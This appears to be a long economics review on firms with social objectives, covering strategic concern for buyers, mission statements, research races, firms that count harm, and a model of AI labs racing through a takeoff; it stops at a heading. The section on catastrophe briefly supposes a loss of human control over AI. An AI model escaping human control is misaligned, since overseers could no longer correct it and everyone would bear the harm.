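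Without strategic concern, the entrant would have come in at either cost, and the two firms would have sold 2/3 between them. Buyers are therefore better off with the concerned monopolist when e is 0.02 and slightly worse off when it is 0.05, with the change occurring at 1/24. They are better off again between 1/9 and 1/8, where only an entrant with its own social objective would find the market worth entering and the monopolist has to deter it. Total welfare, after subtracting any entry cost, is higher with strategic concern at every entry cost below 1/8. Researchers could test the prediction that established firms show more concern than newcomers.

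### Mission statements that bring rivals along

In all these cases, the commitment raises profit by making a rival cut back, but Albuquerque and Cabral (2021), in *Strategic Leadership in Corporate Social Responsibility*, study markets where it does so by leading the rival to follow the firm's example. The owners in their model also want only profit, and they commit the firm through a mission statement.

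Two firms choose between an old technology and a clean one that is cheap to use only if both adopt it. Electric cars are an example, since a single manufacturer may not sell enough of them to bring about better batteries. With cost figures that fit the model's assumptions, each firm earns 0.056 if both keep the old technology and 0.083 if both switch. If only one switches, its costs are so high that it sells nothing, and the other earns 0.125 as a monopolist. Profit maximizers therefore both keep the old technology, although each would earn more if both switched.

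Now suppose that each firm's mission statement makes it value clean production at 0.05. If the rival switches, switching is worth 0.083 + 0.05, or 0.133, compared with 0.125 for keeping the old technology. If the rival does not switch, keeping the old technology is worth 0.056, compared with 0.05 for switching. Each firm now wants to do what the other does, so both can switch and earn 0.083 in money. Neither firm's owners would then want to withdraw their mission statement, because the rival would return to the old technology and profits would fall back to 0.056. But a mission statement achieves nothing if only one firm adopts it. Albuquerque and Cabral see a role for a leader that commits first and expects its rival to follow.

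Mutual commitment thus raises profits here, while it lowers them in the quantity game. But the gain is not guaranteed. Two firms with mission statements might both still keep the old technology, since each would be right to do so if it expected the other to. Albuquerque and Cabral regard this outcome as less reasonable, but it remains possible in the model.

### Visible and hard to reverse

Profit-seeking owners gain from a commitment to social concern only if their rival knows about it and they cannot secretly cancel it. Once the rival had cut its output, the owners would earn more by telling their manager to ignore consumers, and a rival that expects this has no reason to cut output. Owners who sincerely care about consumers would not want to cancel the commitment, but owners who care only about profit need to either give control to someone who would refuse to cancel it, or bind themselves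 in some other way.

Albuquerque and Cabral see a limitation in the older work on delegation, because its results require that owners cannot secretly renegotiate a manager's contract. They find it more reasonable to assume that owners can commit to a public mission statement. Fershtman and Judd defend the contracts by arguing that firms seldom change them and that managers would learn one another's incentives by competing repeatedly, though they did not model that learning.

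Another difficulty is that the rival's owners could fix their firm's output so that firm 1 cannot influence it. If they order their manager to sell exactly 1/3 whatever happens, firm 1 gains nothing from concern and does best to sell 1/3 too. Both firms then earn 1/9, more than when both commit to aggressive objectives. Fershtman and Judd reply that owners do not know future demand when they write the contract, and a fixed order would prevent the manager from adjusting to it. The argument for strategic concern is therefore weaker in a stable market, where fixing output sacrifices little profit.

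A company charter only partly meets these requirements. Rivals can read the purpose in a public benefit corporation's certificate, but they cannot see how much weight the firm gives it. If the purpose is broad enough to cover both benefits and harms, rivals may not even know whether to expect more output or less.

A commitment in the charter is fairly easy to reverse. Delaware law leaves directors so much discretion that a board could give buyers a large weight one year and a small one the next without amending the certificate. Albuquerque and Cabral cite Hart and Zingales, who similarly question how far a mission statement can bind directors when the law defers to their business judgment, and who propose that shareholders vote on the statement. The certificate can also be amended, as Anthropic's has been.

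A charter probably does more through the people it attracts than through its legal force. Albuquerque and Cabral point to directors and chief executives with a reputation for social concern, and to investors who want it. Allbirds, a shoe company, told prospective shareholders that it would maintain a minimum rating for its environmental and social conduct. In 2021 an activist investor placed three directors on Exxon's board, aiming to cut the company's carbon footprint. Outsiders can check a rating, and a director who resigns because the company changes course makes that change public. A general statement of purpose provides no such check unless someone is willing to act on it.

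### Telling strategic from sincere concern

Albuquerque and Cabral argue that outsiders cannot tell from shareholders' behaviour whether they support a social mission for its own sake or for the profit it brings through its effect on rivals. A rival does not need to know which, as long as it can rely on the mission to last.

Their claim is strongest for a single market at a single time. The models imply that profit-seeking and sincere owners would act differently in other settings. Profit-seeking owners would choose no social concern for a monopoly that no entrant threatens or for a firm that competes on price, and they would choose less of it as the number of rivals grew. A sincere owner might give social concern the same weight in all these cases. A very high weight does not prove sincerity, since a profit-seeking monopolist may adopt one to keep a newcomer out.

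In practice, these comparisons require figures on costs and demand that outsiders seldom have. A company might also be generous in a market where it has no rivals to protect its reputation in a market where it does. The owners' motive would matter most to buyers if the last rival left and no other was likely to enter. Owners who had adopted concern for its effect on competitors would then earn more by abandoning it, and the price would rise from 0.219 with two concerned firms to the monopoly price of 0.5.

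## Why concerned firms may also invest more in research

The models so far hold production costs fixed. In many industries, firms also compete through research that lowers costs or creates new products, and concern for customers could affect this research too. Cutting the unit cost by a cent saves more money for a firm that sells more units, and a socially concerned firm usually sells more. It is less clear that concern makes a firm try harder to be first with a discovery, since that depends largely on whether the firm cares who makes it.

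### Research that lowers costs

Buccella, Fanti and Gori (2021), in *R&D innovation with socially responsible firms*, start from a 1988 model by d'Aspremont and Jacquemin, in which two firms do research and then compete on quantity. Both firms maximize π + θ·CS, with the same θ. Each firm first decides whether to invest in research, then how much to invest, and then how much to produce. Lowering unit cost by x costs a firm γx²/2, so each further reduction costs more than the last, and a higher γ makes research more expensive. Patents stop the rival from using the results.

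One again solves the game backwards. Suppose that the highest price anyone would pay exceeds the initial unit cost by 1. If the firms have lowered their costs by x₁ and x₂, firm 1 sells

q₁ = (1 + (2 − θ)x₁ − (1 − θ)x₂)/(3 − 2θ).

Firm 1's research thus raises its own output and lowers its rival's. At the research stage, firm 1 invests until the cost of slightly more research equals the gain from it:

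γx₁ = q₁ + (q₁ − θQ)·(1 − θ)/(3 − 2θ).

The first term on the right, q₁, is the saving on the units that firm 1 produces. The second arises because the rival sells less when firm 1's costs fall, which raises the price of firm 1's q₁ units. A concerned firm values this second effect less, because the higher price also hurts the buyers of all Q units.

Concern therefore strengthens one motive for research and weakens the other. With γ = 4, the two terms are 0.375 and 0.125 for profit maximizers, and 0.434 and 0.080 for firms with θ = 0.2. The total rises from 0.500 to 0.514. When both firms invest, each lowers its cost by

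x = N/(γ(3 − 2θ)² − N), where N = 4 − 5θ + 2θ².

The cost reduction from research increases with θ, and so does output, both directly and because costs are lower. But the effect on research is small. Raising θ from 0 to 0.2 increases output by 16 per cent but the cost reduction by only 3 per cent, from 0.125 to 0.129. Even at θ = 0.4, the cost reduction is only 9 per cent larger than at θ = 0.

### When investing stops being a dilemma

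Two profit maximizers in this model would both earn more if neither did research. Each invests anyway, because it would gain at its rival's expense by investing alone and would fall behind if only its rival invested. The table gives one firm's results with γ = 4. For a profit maximizer, the value of its objective is its profit.

| Who invests | θ = 0: profit | θ = 0.2: objective | θ = 0.2: profit |
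|---|---|---|---|
| Neither firm | 0.111 | 0.148 | 0.089 |
| Both firms | 0.109 | 0.155 | 0.080 |
| Only this firm | 0.143 | 0.181 | 0.113 |
| Only the rival | 0.082 | 0.127 | 0.059 |

At θ = 0.2, both firms still invest, but each now prefers this to the outcome in which neither does. Buyers gain from the lower price, and the firms value that gain enough to make up for their lost profit. The prisoner's dilemma disappears when

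γ > 2N/(θ(3 − 2θ)²(5 − 2θ)).

With γ = 4, a θ above about 0.045 is enough. If research costs half as much (γ = 2), θ must be above about 0.09, because the firms invest more heavily against each other when research is cheaper.

Buccella and colleagues describe this outcome as a gain for firms and consumers alike. The firms gain only by their own standards, since each earns a profit of 0.080 instead of 0.089. The same equations imply that mutual investment lowers profit at every θ when research does not spill over to the rival. Owners who adopted social concern purely for profit would therefore regret the research contest, while sincerely concerned owners would not.

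### A friendly firm, an ordinary rival and leaking knowledge

Leal, García and Lee (2019), in *Sequencing R&D decisions with a consumer-friendly firm and spillovers*, study a market where only one firm is concerned. Its owner chooses θ to maximize profit and leaves research and output to a manager who maximizes π + θ·CS. The other firm maximizes profit. Each firm's unit cost falls by its own research plus a share β of its rival's, where β ranges from 0 (no spillovers) to 1 (both firms benefit equally from all research). Research that lowers a firm's own unit cost by x costs x²/2, and unit cost rises with output.

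If no research leaks between the firms and they choose their research at the same time, the owner picks a θ of about 0.17. When the highest price is again 1 above the initial unit cost, the friendly firm lowers its cost by 0.30 and earns 0.094, while its rival lowers its cost by 0.26 and earns 0.084. If neither firm were concerned, each would lower its cost by 0.27 and earn 0.093. Concern moves research from the rival to the friendly firm and raises the total by only about 3 per cent.

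Research that leaks to the rival also lowers the rival's costs. The friendly firm's research still makes the rival sell less if the leakage β is below 1/(4 − θ), which is about a quarter for small θ. Above that level, the rival's cost saving outweighs the tougher competition, so the friendly firm's research makes the rival sell more.

The order in which the firms choose how much to invest in research also matters. The table shows its effect when an owner sets θ with that order in mind.

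| Who chooses research first | Friendly firm invests more than its rival | Friendly firm earns more than its rival |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | At every β | If β is below 0.82 |
| The profit-maximizing firm | If β is below 0.66 | At every β |
| The friendly firm | At every β | If β is below 0.53 |

A friendly firm can earn less than its rival but still more than it would without concern. If all research leaks and the firms choose at the same time, it earns 0.1455, compared with 0.1453 without concern, while its rival earns 0.1464. When the friendly firm chooses first, its owner sets a lower θ as leaks increase, and chooses no concern when β is above about 0.74. When the friendly firm chooses second, it can benefit from its rival's research before deciding how much to do itself, which probably explains why it always earns more.

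Leal and colleagues also let each firm decide whether to set its research level early or late. If β is below about 0.2, both firms choose in the same period. If it is above about 0.26, one leads and the other follows, but the model does not determine which. Between these values the outcome changes several times, and from 0.225 to 0.25 no pair of timing choices is stable. The friendly firm is therefore most likely to have both more research and higher profit when β is low, meaning it can keep its results to itself.

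Some evidence from outside the models links social responsibility to innovation. Jia, Gao and Billings (2022), in *Corporate Social Responsibility and Technological Innovation*, find that more socially responsible firms have more patents, weighted by citations from later patents, after allowing for how well the firms treat their employees. But social responsibility in such data covers much more than a weight on consumer surplus, and firms may adopt it only to set their products apart. Chávez-Bustamante and Troncoso-Valverde, in *From Substitutes to Complements*, model a profit-maximizing firm that does this. In their model, a small commitment to social projects makes technical research less worthwhile, but a large one makes it more worthwhile because a distinctive product lets the firm keep more of what the research saves. The correlation with patents could therefore arise even if firms had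 no concern for buyers.

### A race to be first

In both models, a firm that invests is certain to lower its cost, and its rival can lower its own cost too. But in many research contests only one firm wins the patent or the lead in a new market, and social concern can affect investment quite differently there.

The race below is a simple illustration, not a published model. Two firms are trying to make the same discovery. Firm i succeeds at rate xᵢ, so its chance of success in any short period is xᵢ times the period's length. The combined rate is X = x₁ + x₂, so the first success comes after 1/X years on average, and firm i wins with probability xᵢ/X. Society receives a benefit B when either firm first succeeds. Everyone discounts the future at rate r, so a benefit is worth less the later it arrives.

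Suppose that firm i gives the benefit a weight θ and does not care who makes the discovery. The expected present value of the benefit to the firm is

θB·X/(r + X).

Differentiating with respect to xᵢ gives the extra incentive to speed up:

θB·r/(r + X)².

Now suppose that the firm values the benefit only when it wins itself, perhaps because it expects its rival to waste or misuse the discovery. Then X in the numerator becomes xᵢ, and the derivative is

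θB·(r + xⱼ)/(r + X)²,

where xⱼ is the rival's rate. With r = 0.05 and both rates at 0.5, the incentive is 0.045θB in the first case and 0.499θB in the second, eleven times as much.

Suppose firm i raises its rate from 0.5 to 0.6. The average wait for the discovery falls from a year to about 11 months, which at a discount rate of 5 per cent raises the present value of the benefit by only about 0.4 per cent of B. But the firm's chance of winning rises from 50 to about 55 per cent. If it values only its own success, it gains about 4.6 per cent of B, because most of its extra successes would otherwise have been its rival's.

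The table shows how the incentive changes with the rival's speed, with firm i's rate fixed at 0.5. The figures are multiples of θB.

| Rival's rate | Firm values the benefit whoever wins | Firm values it only when it wins |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.165 | 0.165 |
| 0.1 | 0.118 | 0.355 |
| 0.5 | 0.045 | 0.499 |
| 2 | 0.008 | 0.315 |

Without a rival, wanting a discovery made and wanting to be the one to make it are identical motives. A rival with a success rate of 2 per year would succeed in about six months on average, so a firm that only wants the discovery made can bring it forward very little. A firm that wants to make the discovery itself has more to lose from a fast rival. Its incentive to invest also falls eventually as the rival gets faster, because a little more effort hardly changes its chances against a very fast rival, but it falls much more slowly.

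A firm that cares about all buyers competes harder in the output market than one that cares only about its own customers, but less hard in the research race. Extra output adds to what the rival sells, so all buyers benefit from the lower price. An extra research success often just replaces one by the rival, so a firm that cares about all buyers gains little from it.

Most firms would fall somewhere between the two cases. If firm i believes that its rival's success would bring a share s of the benefit, its extra incentive is

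θB·(r + (1 − s)xⱼ)/(r + X)².

With both rates at 0.5, a firm that expects its rival to deliver 90 per cent of the benefit has an incentive of 0.091θB, twice that of a firm that sees no difference between itself and its rival. Even slight distrust of a rival can therefore matter more than the wish to bring the benefit forward. AI developers appeal to both motives when they argue for speed.

The discount rate r also matters, and it can represent anything that makes a later benefit less valuable. At r = 0.5, the two incentives are 0.222θB and 0.444θB, so a firm that considers delay very harmful has a strong reason to hurry even if it does not care who wins.

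The winner's profit also gives a firm a reason to race, whether or not it is concerned. A prize V that goes only to the winner has the same effect as a benefit valued only on winning, so with both rates at 0.5 it contributes 0.499V. Suppose that B is ten times V and θ is 0.2. Concern for the benefit whoever wins then raises the incentive to speed up by 18 per cent, while concern for it only on winning triples the incentive. (The illustration leaves out the cost of research, so these figures describe the pressure to speed up and not how fast the firms would go.)

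### What published races include

Economists have published few patent-race models in which a firm maximizes π + θ·CS. In the nearest models, a profit-seeking firm competes with a public firm that maximizes total welfare, and in the simplest of these, the public firm slows the race.

Delbono and Denicolò (1991), in *Regulating Innovative Activity*, study a research race in which the winner takes everything and neither firm learns from the other's work. Two private firms spend too much on research because they duplicate each other's work. If a public firm replaces one of them, both firms invest less and the innovation arrives later on average, but welfare is higher.

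In the illustration, a private firm counts the whole prize when it wins, including the part it takes from its rival, while a welfare-maximizing firm counts only the benefit of an earlier discovery. With discovery rates of 0.5 and a discount rate of 5 per cent, the welfare-maximizing firm would therefore have the stronger incentive only if society's benefit were more than eleven times the private prize. Whitmeyer (2026), in *Distributional Competition*, finds the same kind of excess in a more general race, where firms can choose any probability distribution over discovery dates. Breakthroughs in that race come sooner than a planner would choose. However, the planner counts only the competitors' prizes and costs, so large benefits to outsiders could reverse this result.

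Bontems and Vercammen (2006) point out that earlier models of R&D races, including Delbono and Denicolò's, assume that society gains no more from the innovation than the winner does. Their preliminary draft about agricultural biotechnology, *Public regulation of R&D racings*, includes wider benefits to society. In their model, later innovations build on the discovery, and a private winner may charge a monopoly price. The public firm invests especially aggressively when both effects are large.

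Suppose research costs are such that, under their equations, two private firms would each succeed with probability 0.26. A public firm facing one private firm would then choose a probability of 0.22 if society's benefit equals the private prize, and 0.73 if it is three times as large. Far less than an elevenfold benefit is enough here because the race takes place only once. If both firms fail, nobody ever makes the discovery, so the public firm's effort matters whenever its rival fails. In a continuing race, the rival would probably succeed a little later and deliver the same benefit, so concern for that benefit is a weaker reason to invest.

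A public body's budget may affect research investment more than its aims do. According to *University-firm competition in basic research and university funding policy*, a university and a firm together invest more in basic research than two profit-seeking firms only if the university's public funding exceeds the private profit motive.

Wang, Leung and Kwok (2015), in *Stochastic control model for R&D race in a mixed duopoly with spillovers*, cite the race to sequence the human genome between the company Celera Genomics and the public Human Genome Project. The project received public funds because people feared that Celera would monopolize the information. That fear was more about who would win than about how soon the sequence would be finished. Their model fixes the public firm's research in advance, so that firm cannot react during the race. They study how the private firm responds and which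 fixed level would maximize social welfare. Naseem (2002), in *Essays on Mixed Oligopoly and Agricultural R&D*, also models a race between a welfare-maximizing public firm and a profit-maximizing firm.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) separates the contest for a commercial prize from the gains of arriving earlier. The AI labs in its model do not value their customers' gains, but they risk losing everything in a catastrophe. At the assumed racing speed, another month of delay would lower the cumulative hazard, the monthly rate of catastrophe added up over the whole period, by 0.083. Impatience and the fact that each lab bears only part of the danger it adds would justify forgoing a reduction of only 0.0075, so the contest has to account for the rest. Gan sets the strength of the contest so that the labs choose the assumed speed. The contest's large share therefore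 follows partly from that assumption and does not measure how real labs behave.

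## Why a firm that counts the harm it does may hold back

Most of the models so far involve goods and discoveries that harm nobody. But many products harm people, and some observers fear that advanced AI could harm everyone. A firm that counts such harm has a reason to produce or research less. On this view, one can predict little about how a socially concerned firm will behave without knowing which effects it counts and how heavily.

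### Where expansion stops

Suppose that each unit firm 1 sells damages people outside the market. The firm values the damage from one unit at δ and still puts a weight θ on consumer surplus. Its objective is

V = (1 − q₁ − q₂)q₁ + θ·Q²/2 − δq₁,

and its best output satisfies

1 − 2q₁ − q₂ + θQ − δ = 0.

At the ordinary duopoly outputs of 1/3, the first three terms cancel and Q is 2/3. The firm therefore wants to sell more than a profit maximizer only if

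θ·(2/3) > δ.

At θ = 0.2, the turning point is δ = 0.133. A firm that counts only benefits (δ = 0) always expands, and one that counts only harm (θ = 0) always cuts back. Against a profit-maximizing rival, the outputs settle at

q₁ = (1 + θ − 2δ)/(3 − θ) and q₂ = (1 − θ + δ)/(3 − θ).

| Firm 1's weights | Firm 1's output | Firm 2's output | Total output | Firm 1's profit | Firm 2's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
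| θ = 0, δ = 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.667 | 0.111 | 0.111 |
| θ = 0.2, δ = 0 | 0.429 | 0.286 | 0.714 | 0.122 | 0.082 |
| θ = 0.2, δ = 0.133 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.667 | 0.111 | 0.111 |
| θ = 0.2, δ = 0.2 | 0.286 | 0.357 | 0.643 | 0.102 | 0.128 |
| θ = 0, δ = 0.2 | 0.200 | 0.400 | 0.600 | 0.080 | 0.160 |

At the turning point, the firm sells exactly as much as an ordinary firm would, so an outsider who saw only its output might conclude that it had no social concerns.

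It is natural to assume that the firm gives a dollar of damage the same weight as a dollar of buyers' gain. If a unit does damage h, then δ = θh, and θ drops out of the condition, so the firm expands whenever h is below 2/3. But an extra unit raises total welfare only if its damage is less than its price, which is 1/3. When h is between 1/3 and 2/3, the firm expands although society would be better off with less output. For example, at h = 0.5 and θ = 0.2, it sells 0.357 and welfare falls from 0.111 to 0.109. The firm fails to hold back, even though it counts the harm fully, because it also counts everything buyers save when the price falls but ignores what its rival loses.

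### The rival's reply

When concern for harm does lead a firm to cut back, a profit-maximizing rival replaces some of the lost output. In the last row of the table, firm 1 sells 0.133 less than an ordinary firm and its rival sells 0.067 more. Breton, Crettez and Hayek (2021), in *Corporate Social Responsibility, Profits, and Welfare in a Duopolistic Market*, study firms that maximize profit minus a weight times their own output, and allow for products that differ. In their equations, the rival replaces half of the cut if the products are identical, and a quarter if one more unit from a firm lowers its rival's price only half as much as its own. Total output falls in both cases.

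Committing to care about harm has the opposite effect on a rival from committing to care about buyers. It leads the rival to expand, which lowers the firm's profit, so owners who want only profit would not choose it for its effect on the rival. They might choose it if buyers paid more for restraint. In the model of Breton and colleagues, when products are nearly identical, it becomes profitable once each extra dollar of weight on harm raises what buyers will pay by about 25 cents. Without such a premium, a firm that holds back probably does so because its owners or managers sincerely care about the harm.

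In the example above, the firm chooses the same output whether it counts only its own damage or its rival's as well, because it takes its rival's output as given and each unit does the same damage. The distinction does matter if the firm can set its output first. A leader that ignores the damage would sell 1/2. With δ = 0.2, a leader that counts only its own damage sells 0.3, while one that counts the damage from both firms sells 0.4, because its rival would replace half of any cut.

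Holding back can also reduce welfare overall. In one of the simulations by Borsenberger and colleagues, a firm that counts 30 per cent of the social cost of emissions sells 8.43 units instead of 9.20 and uses a cleaner, more expensive technology. Its rival increases its sales from 9.20 to 9.39. Total emissions fall by about 5 per cent, but welfare also falls, from 224.3 to 221.9, because the two firms were already selling much less than the 12.83 units each that would be best for society, and holding back reduces their total sales further.

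A government's response can completely cancel the effect of this restraint. Villena adds a regulator who sets the welfare-maximizing tax on emissions. If one of two firms counts all the environmental damage, the regulator sets a lower tax, the other firm makes up all the lost output, and total damage is the same as if both firms maximized profit.

### Pollution in a large market

Most real firms with a social purpose would claim to care about both customers and the environment. Lambertini and Tampieri study a polluting market in which one such firm competes on quantity with profit-seeking firms. The firm takes into account consumer surplus and its own share of the pollution. They find that concern for pollution reduces the firm's output, while concern for consumers increases it. If the market is large enough, the second effect is larger, and the firm competes more aggressively than its rivals,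 earns more than they do and raises social welfare. These results also hold when the government taxes pollution at the socially optimal rate.

A later model with two firms sets out the functional forms. Lambertini, Palestini and Tampieri (2014), in *CSR in an Asymmetric Duopoly with Environmental Externalities*, give the responsible firm the objective

profit − b·S + θ·CS,

where S is the stock of pollution, b is the firm's sensitivity to it, and both b and θ lie between 0 and 1. Demand is a straight line, and emissions are proportional to output. The firm can also pay for research that reduces pollution, at a cost that rises with the square of the effort. S includes the rival's emissions, but the firm can directly influence only its own production, and the authors interpret the term as its own share.

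The reason why market size matters is easiest to see without the research. Let m be the highest price anyone would pay minus the unit cost, which was 1 in the earlier examples. Two ordinary firms would sell m/3 each, and the condition for expansion becomes

θ·(2/3)·m > δ.

One more unit from the firm lowers the price by the same amount and does the same damage whatever the market's size, but buyers save more in a large market because the price cut applies to more units. At θ = 0.2 and δ = 0.2, the firm holds back when market size m is 1 and expands when m is above 1.5. At m = 2 it sells 0.714, compared with 0.667 for an ordinary firm.

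Lambertini and colleagues find an intermediate case in a medium-sized market. The responsible firm sells more than its rival but earns less, because it pays for research to cut its emissions and the rival does not.

How long the pollution lasts also affects the result. The firm's valuation of the damage from one unit of output, δ, is b times the emissions from that unit, divided by the sum of the discount rate and the rate at which pollution disappears. Suppose each unit of output emits one unit of pollution, b is 0.02 and the discount rate is 5 per cent a year. If 5 per cent of the pollution disappears each year, δ is 0.2, and a firm with θ = 0.2 in a market of size 1 holds back. If 35 per cent disappears each year, δ is 0.05 and the same firm expands.

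The large-market result depends on damage rising in proportion to output while consumer surplus rises with the square of output. If total damage also rose with the square of total output, an extra unit would do more damage in a larger market, just as it would save buyers more. Market size would then not affect the firm's decision, and the firm would expand only if it gave more weight to the benefit than to the damage. The result of Lambertini and Tampieri is therefore a poor guide to harms that grow faster than output.

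A firm that expands despite counting its pollution may even pollute more than a rival that does not count it. Iannucci and Tampieri (2022), in *On the Evolutionary Interplay between Environmental CSR and Emission Tax*, found this at every tax rate in a simulation with four firms. The same happens with two firms and no tax, using their weights of 0.43 on consumer surplus and 0.15 on emissions, and a market size of 0.7. The responsible firm sells 0.273 and cuts its emissions by 0.038 to 0.235, while its profit-maximizing rival sells and emits 0.214. Total emissions are still slightly lower than with two profit-maximizing firms, 0.449 instead of 0.467, because the rival produces less and the responsible firm removes some of its emissions.

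Lambertini and Tampieri (2011), in *Corporate Social Responsibility in a Mixed Oligopoly*, find that a firm that counts the harm it does may also lead its rivals to invest in green technology, and that its presence lowers the optimal pollution tax on them.

### When the harm is a catastrophe

Pollution adds up unit by unit, but many AI researchers worry about a single event, a loss of control over AI, that would ruin every developer along with everyone else. Gan models three labs during a takeoff, the period between AI that automates machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its compute (chips, data centres and electricity) to use for research on more capable models. It uses another 5 per cent for safety research and the rest to serve customers.

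The hazard rises with capability and with the pace of progress, and it falls as the labs learn more about safety. A year of safety research at the baseline rate cuts the hazard at every later stage to about 36 per cent of what it would have been. Slower labs therefore reach each level of capability with more safety knowledge, but they also spend longer at each dangerous level. Each lab's payoff is

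U = e^(−(H₁ + H₂ + H₃)/3) · e^(−rT) · (Πp + B).

The first factor is the chance that no catastrophe occurs, where H₁, H₂ and H₃ are the cumulative hazards from each lab's chosen speed. The second makes a later arrival date, T, less valuable. In the last factor, B is what the lab is worth if it survives, Π is a commercial prize, and p is the lab's chance of winning it. In the baseline, Π is three times B, and a year's head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5.

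Two forces make the labs go faster than they would jointly choose. A lab that speeds up endangers the stakes of all three labs but counts only the danger to its own stake. Gan calls this the hazard externality. Speeding up also improves the lab's chance of taking the prize from the others, although the labs as a group gain nothing from that. The table shows what happens when Gan removes one or both forces. The second column gives the smallest reduction in cumulative hazard for which a lab would accept another month of delay. Under the common rule, every lab must use the same research share, which is chosen to maximize their joint payoff.

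| | Reduction needed for a month's delay | Compute spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labs race | 0.083 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Labs count the danger to all three, but still compete for the prize | 0.0275 | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Labs count only the danger to themselves, with no contest | 0.0075 | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.0025 | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

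How much each force seems to explain depends on which is removed first. If Gan removes the contest first, the chance of catastrophe drops from 75 to 12 per cent, which closes 91 per cent of the gap between the race and the common rule. If the labs already count all the danger, removing the contest lowers the chance from 33 to 6 per cent, which closes only 39 per cent of the gap. The average over the two orders is 65 per cent. The forces multiply each other. A lab that counts a third of the danger it creates needs three times as large a reduction in hazard to accept a month's delay as a lab that counts all of it, whatever its reasons for hurrying.

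These shares also depend on how dangerous the race is. When Gan assumes a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe at full speed, the contest explains 69 per cent of the gap if removed first and 20 per cent if removed second, an average of 44 per cent. The hazard externality then accounts for the larger share, so a lab's willingness to count the danger to others matters more.

### A lab that counts the danger but wants the prize

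The second row of the table is the closest match for labs that sincerely care about safety but also want to lead the industry. These labs slow down a great deal, and the chance of catastrophe falls by more than half. But it remains more than five times as high as under the common rule, because each lab still gains by getting ahead.

"All the danger" in that row means only the danger to the three labs' own stakes. A mission-driven lab might also count what everyone else would lose, which could be vastly more. By the same equations, if all three labs still competed for the prize, each would have to weigh the danger from its research 33 times as heavily as an ordinary lab does before they slowed to the pace of the common rule. A weight of 33 is not absurd for a lab that takes human extinction seriously. Concern for harm can therefore outweigh the prize, but only if it is much stronger than an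 ordinary lab's.

A single lab can achieve much less than a rule that binds all three. If one lab alone adopts the rule's research share, its two rivals cut theirs only from 50 to 35 per cent, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57 per cent. This is 27 per cent of the reduction that the rule would achieve. The restrained lab would finish about four years after its rivals, and its chance of winning the prize would fall from a third to about 1 per cent. If it chose milder restraint and spent 5 per cent of its compute on research, the chance of catastrophe would be 65 per cent.

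According to Gan's equations, a lab that counted the danger to all three labs while its rivals did not would choose a research share between 0.06 and 3.1 per cent. The chance of catastrophe would then be roughly 57 to 65 per cent. The lab's restraint would have value, but it would give up nearly all hope of leading, and its rivals would keep racing. Whether a concerned lab would accept that depends on why it wants to lead.

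The rivals in this example slow down a little, whereas in the quantity game they expand. Once one lab has fallen far behind, each of the others has almost an even chance of the prize, and a further head start adds proportionally less to what it can expect. But when the prize is smaller relative to B, Gan finds that rivals speed up in response to a slight slowdown by one lab.

A concerned lab could try to make its work safer instead of slower, much as a polluting firm can clean up its production. But safer research makes speed less dangerous, so the labs give up part of the safety gain by going faster. If all three labs raise safety research from 5 to 25 per cent of compute, they also raise capability research from 50 to 75 per cent, which uses all the remaining compute. The chance of catastrophe then falls from 75 to 54 per cent. With the same amount of safety research and a common rule,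 it would fall to 4 per cent.

In this model, concern for harm leads a lab to hold back only because delay reduces the danger. If labs learned nothing about safety over time, delay would just lengthen their exposure to dangerous systems, and even a lab that counted every possible victim would have no reason to slow down. People who agree about the size of the danger can therefore disagree about speed if they disagree about how much researchers would learn about safety in an extra year.

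Gan presents the numbers as scenarios, not forecasts. The figures of 18 months and 75 per cent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If the takeoff lasted less than about 13 months, the labs would not choose the assumed research share of 50 per cent, however strong the contest.

The payoff leaves out both consumers' gains and the losses that a catastrophe would cause outside the labs, so the common rule maximizes the labs' joint payoff, not social welfare. The rule would delay the most capable systems by more than four years, and the model doesn't count what people who might have benefited from those systems would lose by the delay. Counting their losses would favour more speed, while counting everyone a catastrophe would harm would favour less.

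## The argument that AI's benefits are a reason to build it quickly

Gan's common rule would delay more capable AI systems, and people might die in the meantime of diseases those systems could have helped to cure. Those who want AI built quickly often argue that if AI will save many lives a year, each year of delay means that many more deaths, so a lab that cares about people should hurry. This argument also assumes that the lab's effort would bring the benefits forward, not just determine which lab delivers them, and that hurrying would not put the benefits at too much risk.

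### What AI's leaders expect from it

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described the benefits at length in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He argued that perhaps one major discovery a year drives more than half of all progress in biology, and that scientists could often have made these discoveries much sooner. Biologists knew of the bacterial immune system behind the gene-editing tool CRISPR for about 25 years before anyone realized it could edit genes. Amodei guessed that AI able to do all of a biologist's work would speed up such discoveries at least tenfold and fit 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10. He doubted that it could fit 100 years into one, because cells take time to grow and trials take time to run. The website AI for Less Suffering quotes his estimate that life expectancy might double again, to 150, and his description of 20 per cent annual economic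 growth as a "dream scenario".

By September 2026, Amodei thought AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years (*We Must Pace the Frontier*). The argument for speed is that earlier cures could save people like his father, who died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. Amodei wrote that not building AI would deprive humanity of its benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian powers, but he also called building it too fast "reckless".

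Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said in October 2026 that the world should accept "some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits (Tangermann, *Sam Altman Says the World Is Going to Have to Suffer*, 2026). *OpenAI's Sam Altman says AI benefits justify accepting some risks* (Revell, 2026) reports that he was arguing against Anthropic's call for slower development, and that by bad things he meant misuse, scams and hacks. A society can recover from most of those, so accepting them does not commit anyone to accepting a risk of extinction. Altman has also said that safety, not business pressure, must determine OpenAI's speed (Fortune, *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns*, 2026). At the end of November, OpenAI called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" while Altman asked for limits on how far superintelligence may surpass people (Landymore,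 *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, 2026).

A critic at Resilience complains in *Altman to humanity* (2026) that the industry relies on what AI will supposedly do later instead of what it does now. An argument about delay has to concern future benefits, so this is not a flaw in it, but it does mean that any number of lives used in the argument is a guess.

### What a year's delay costs

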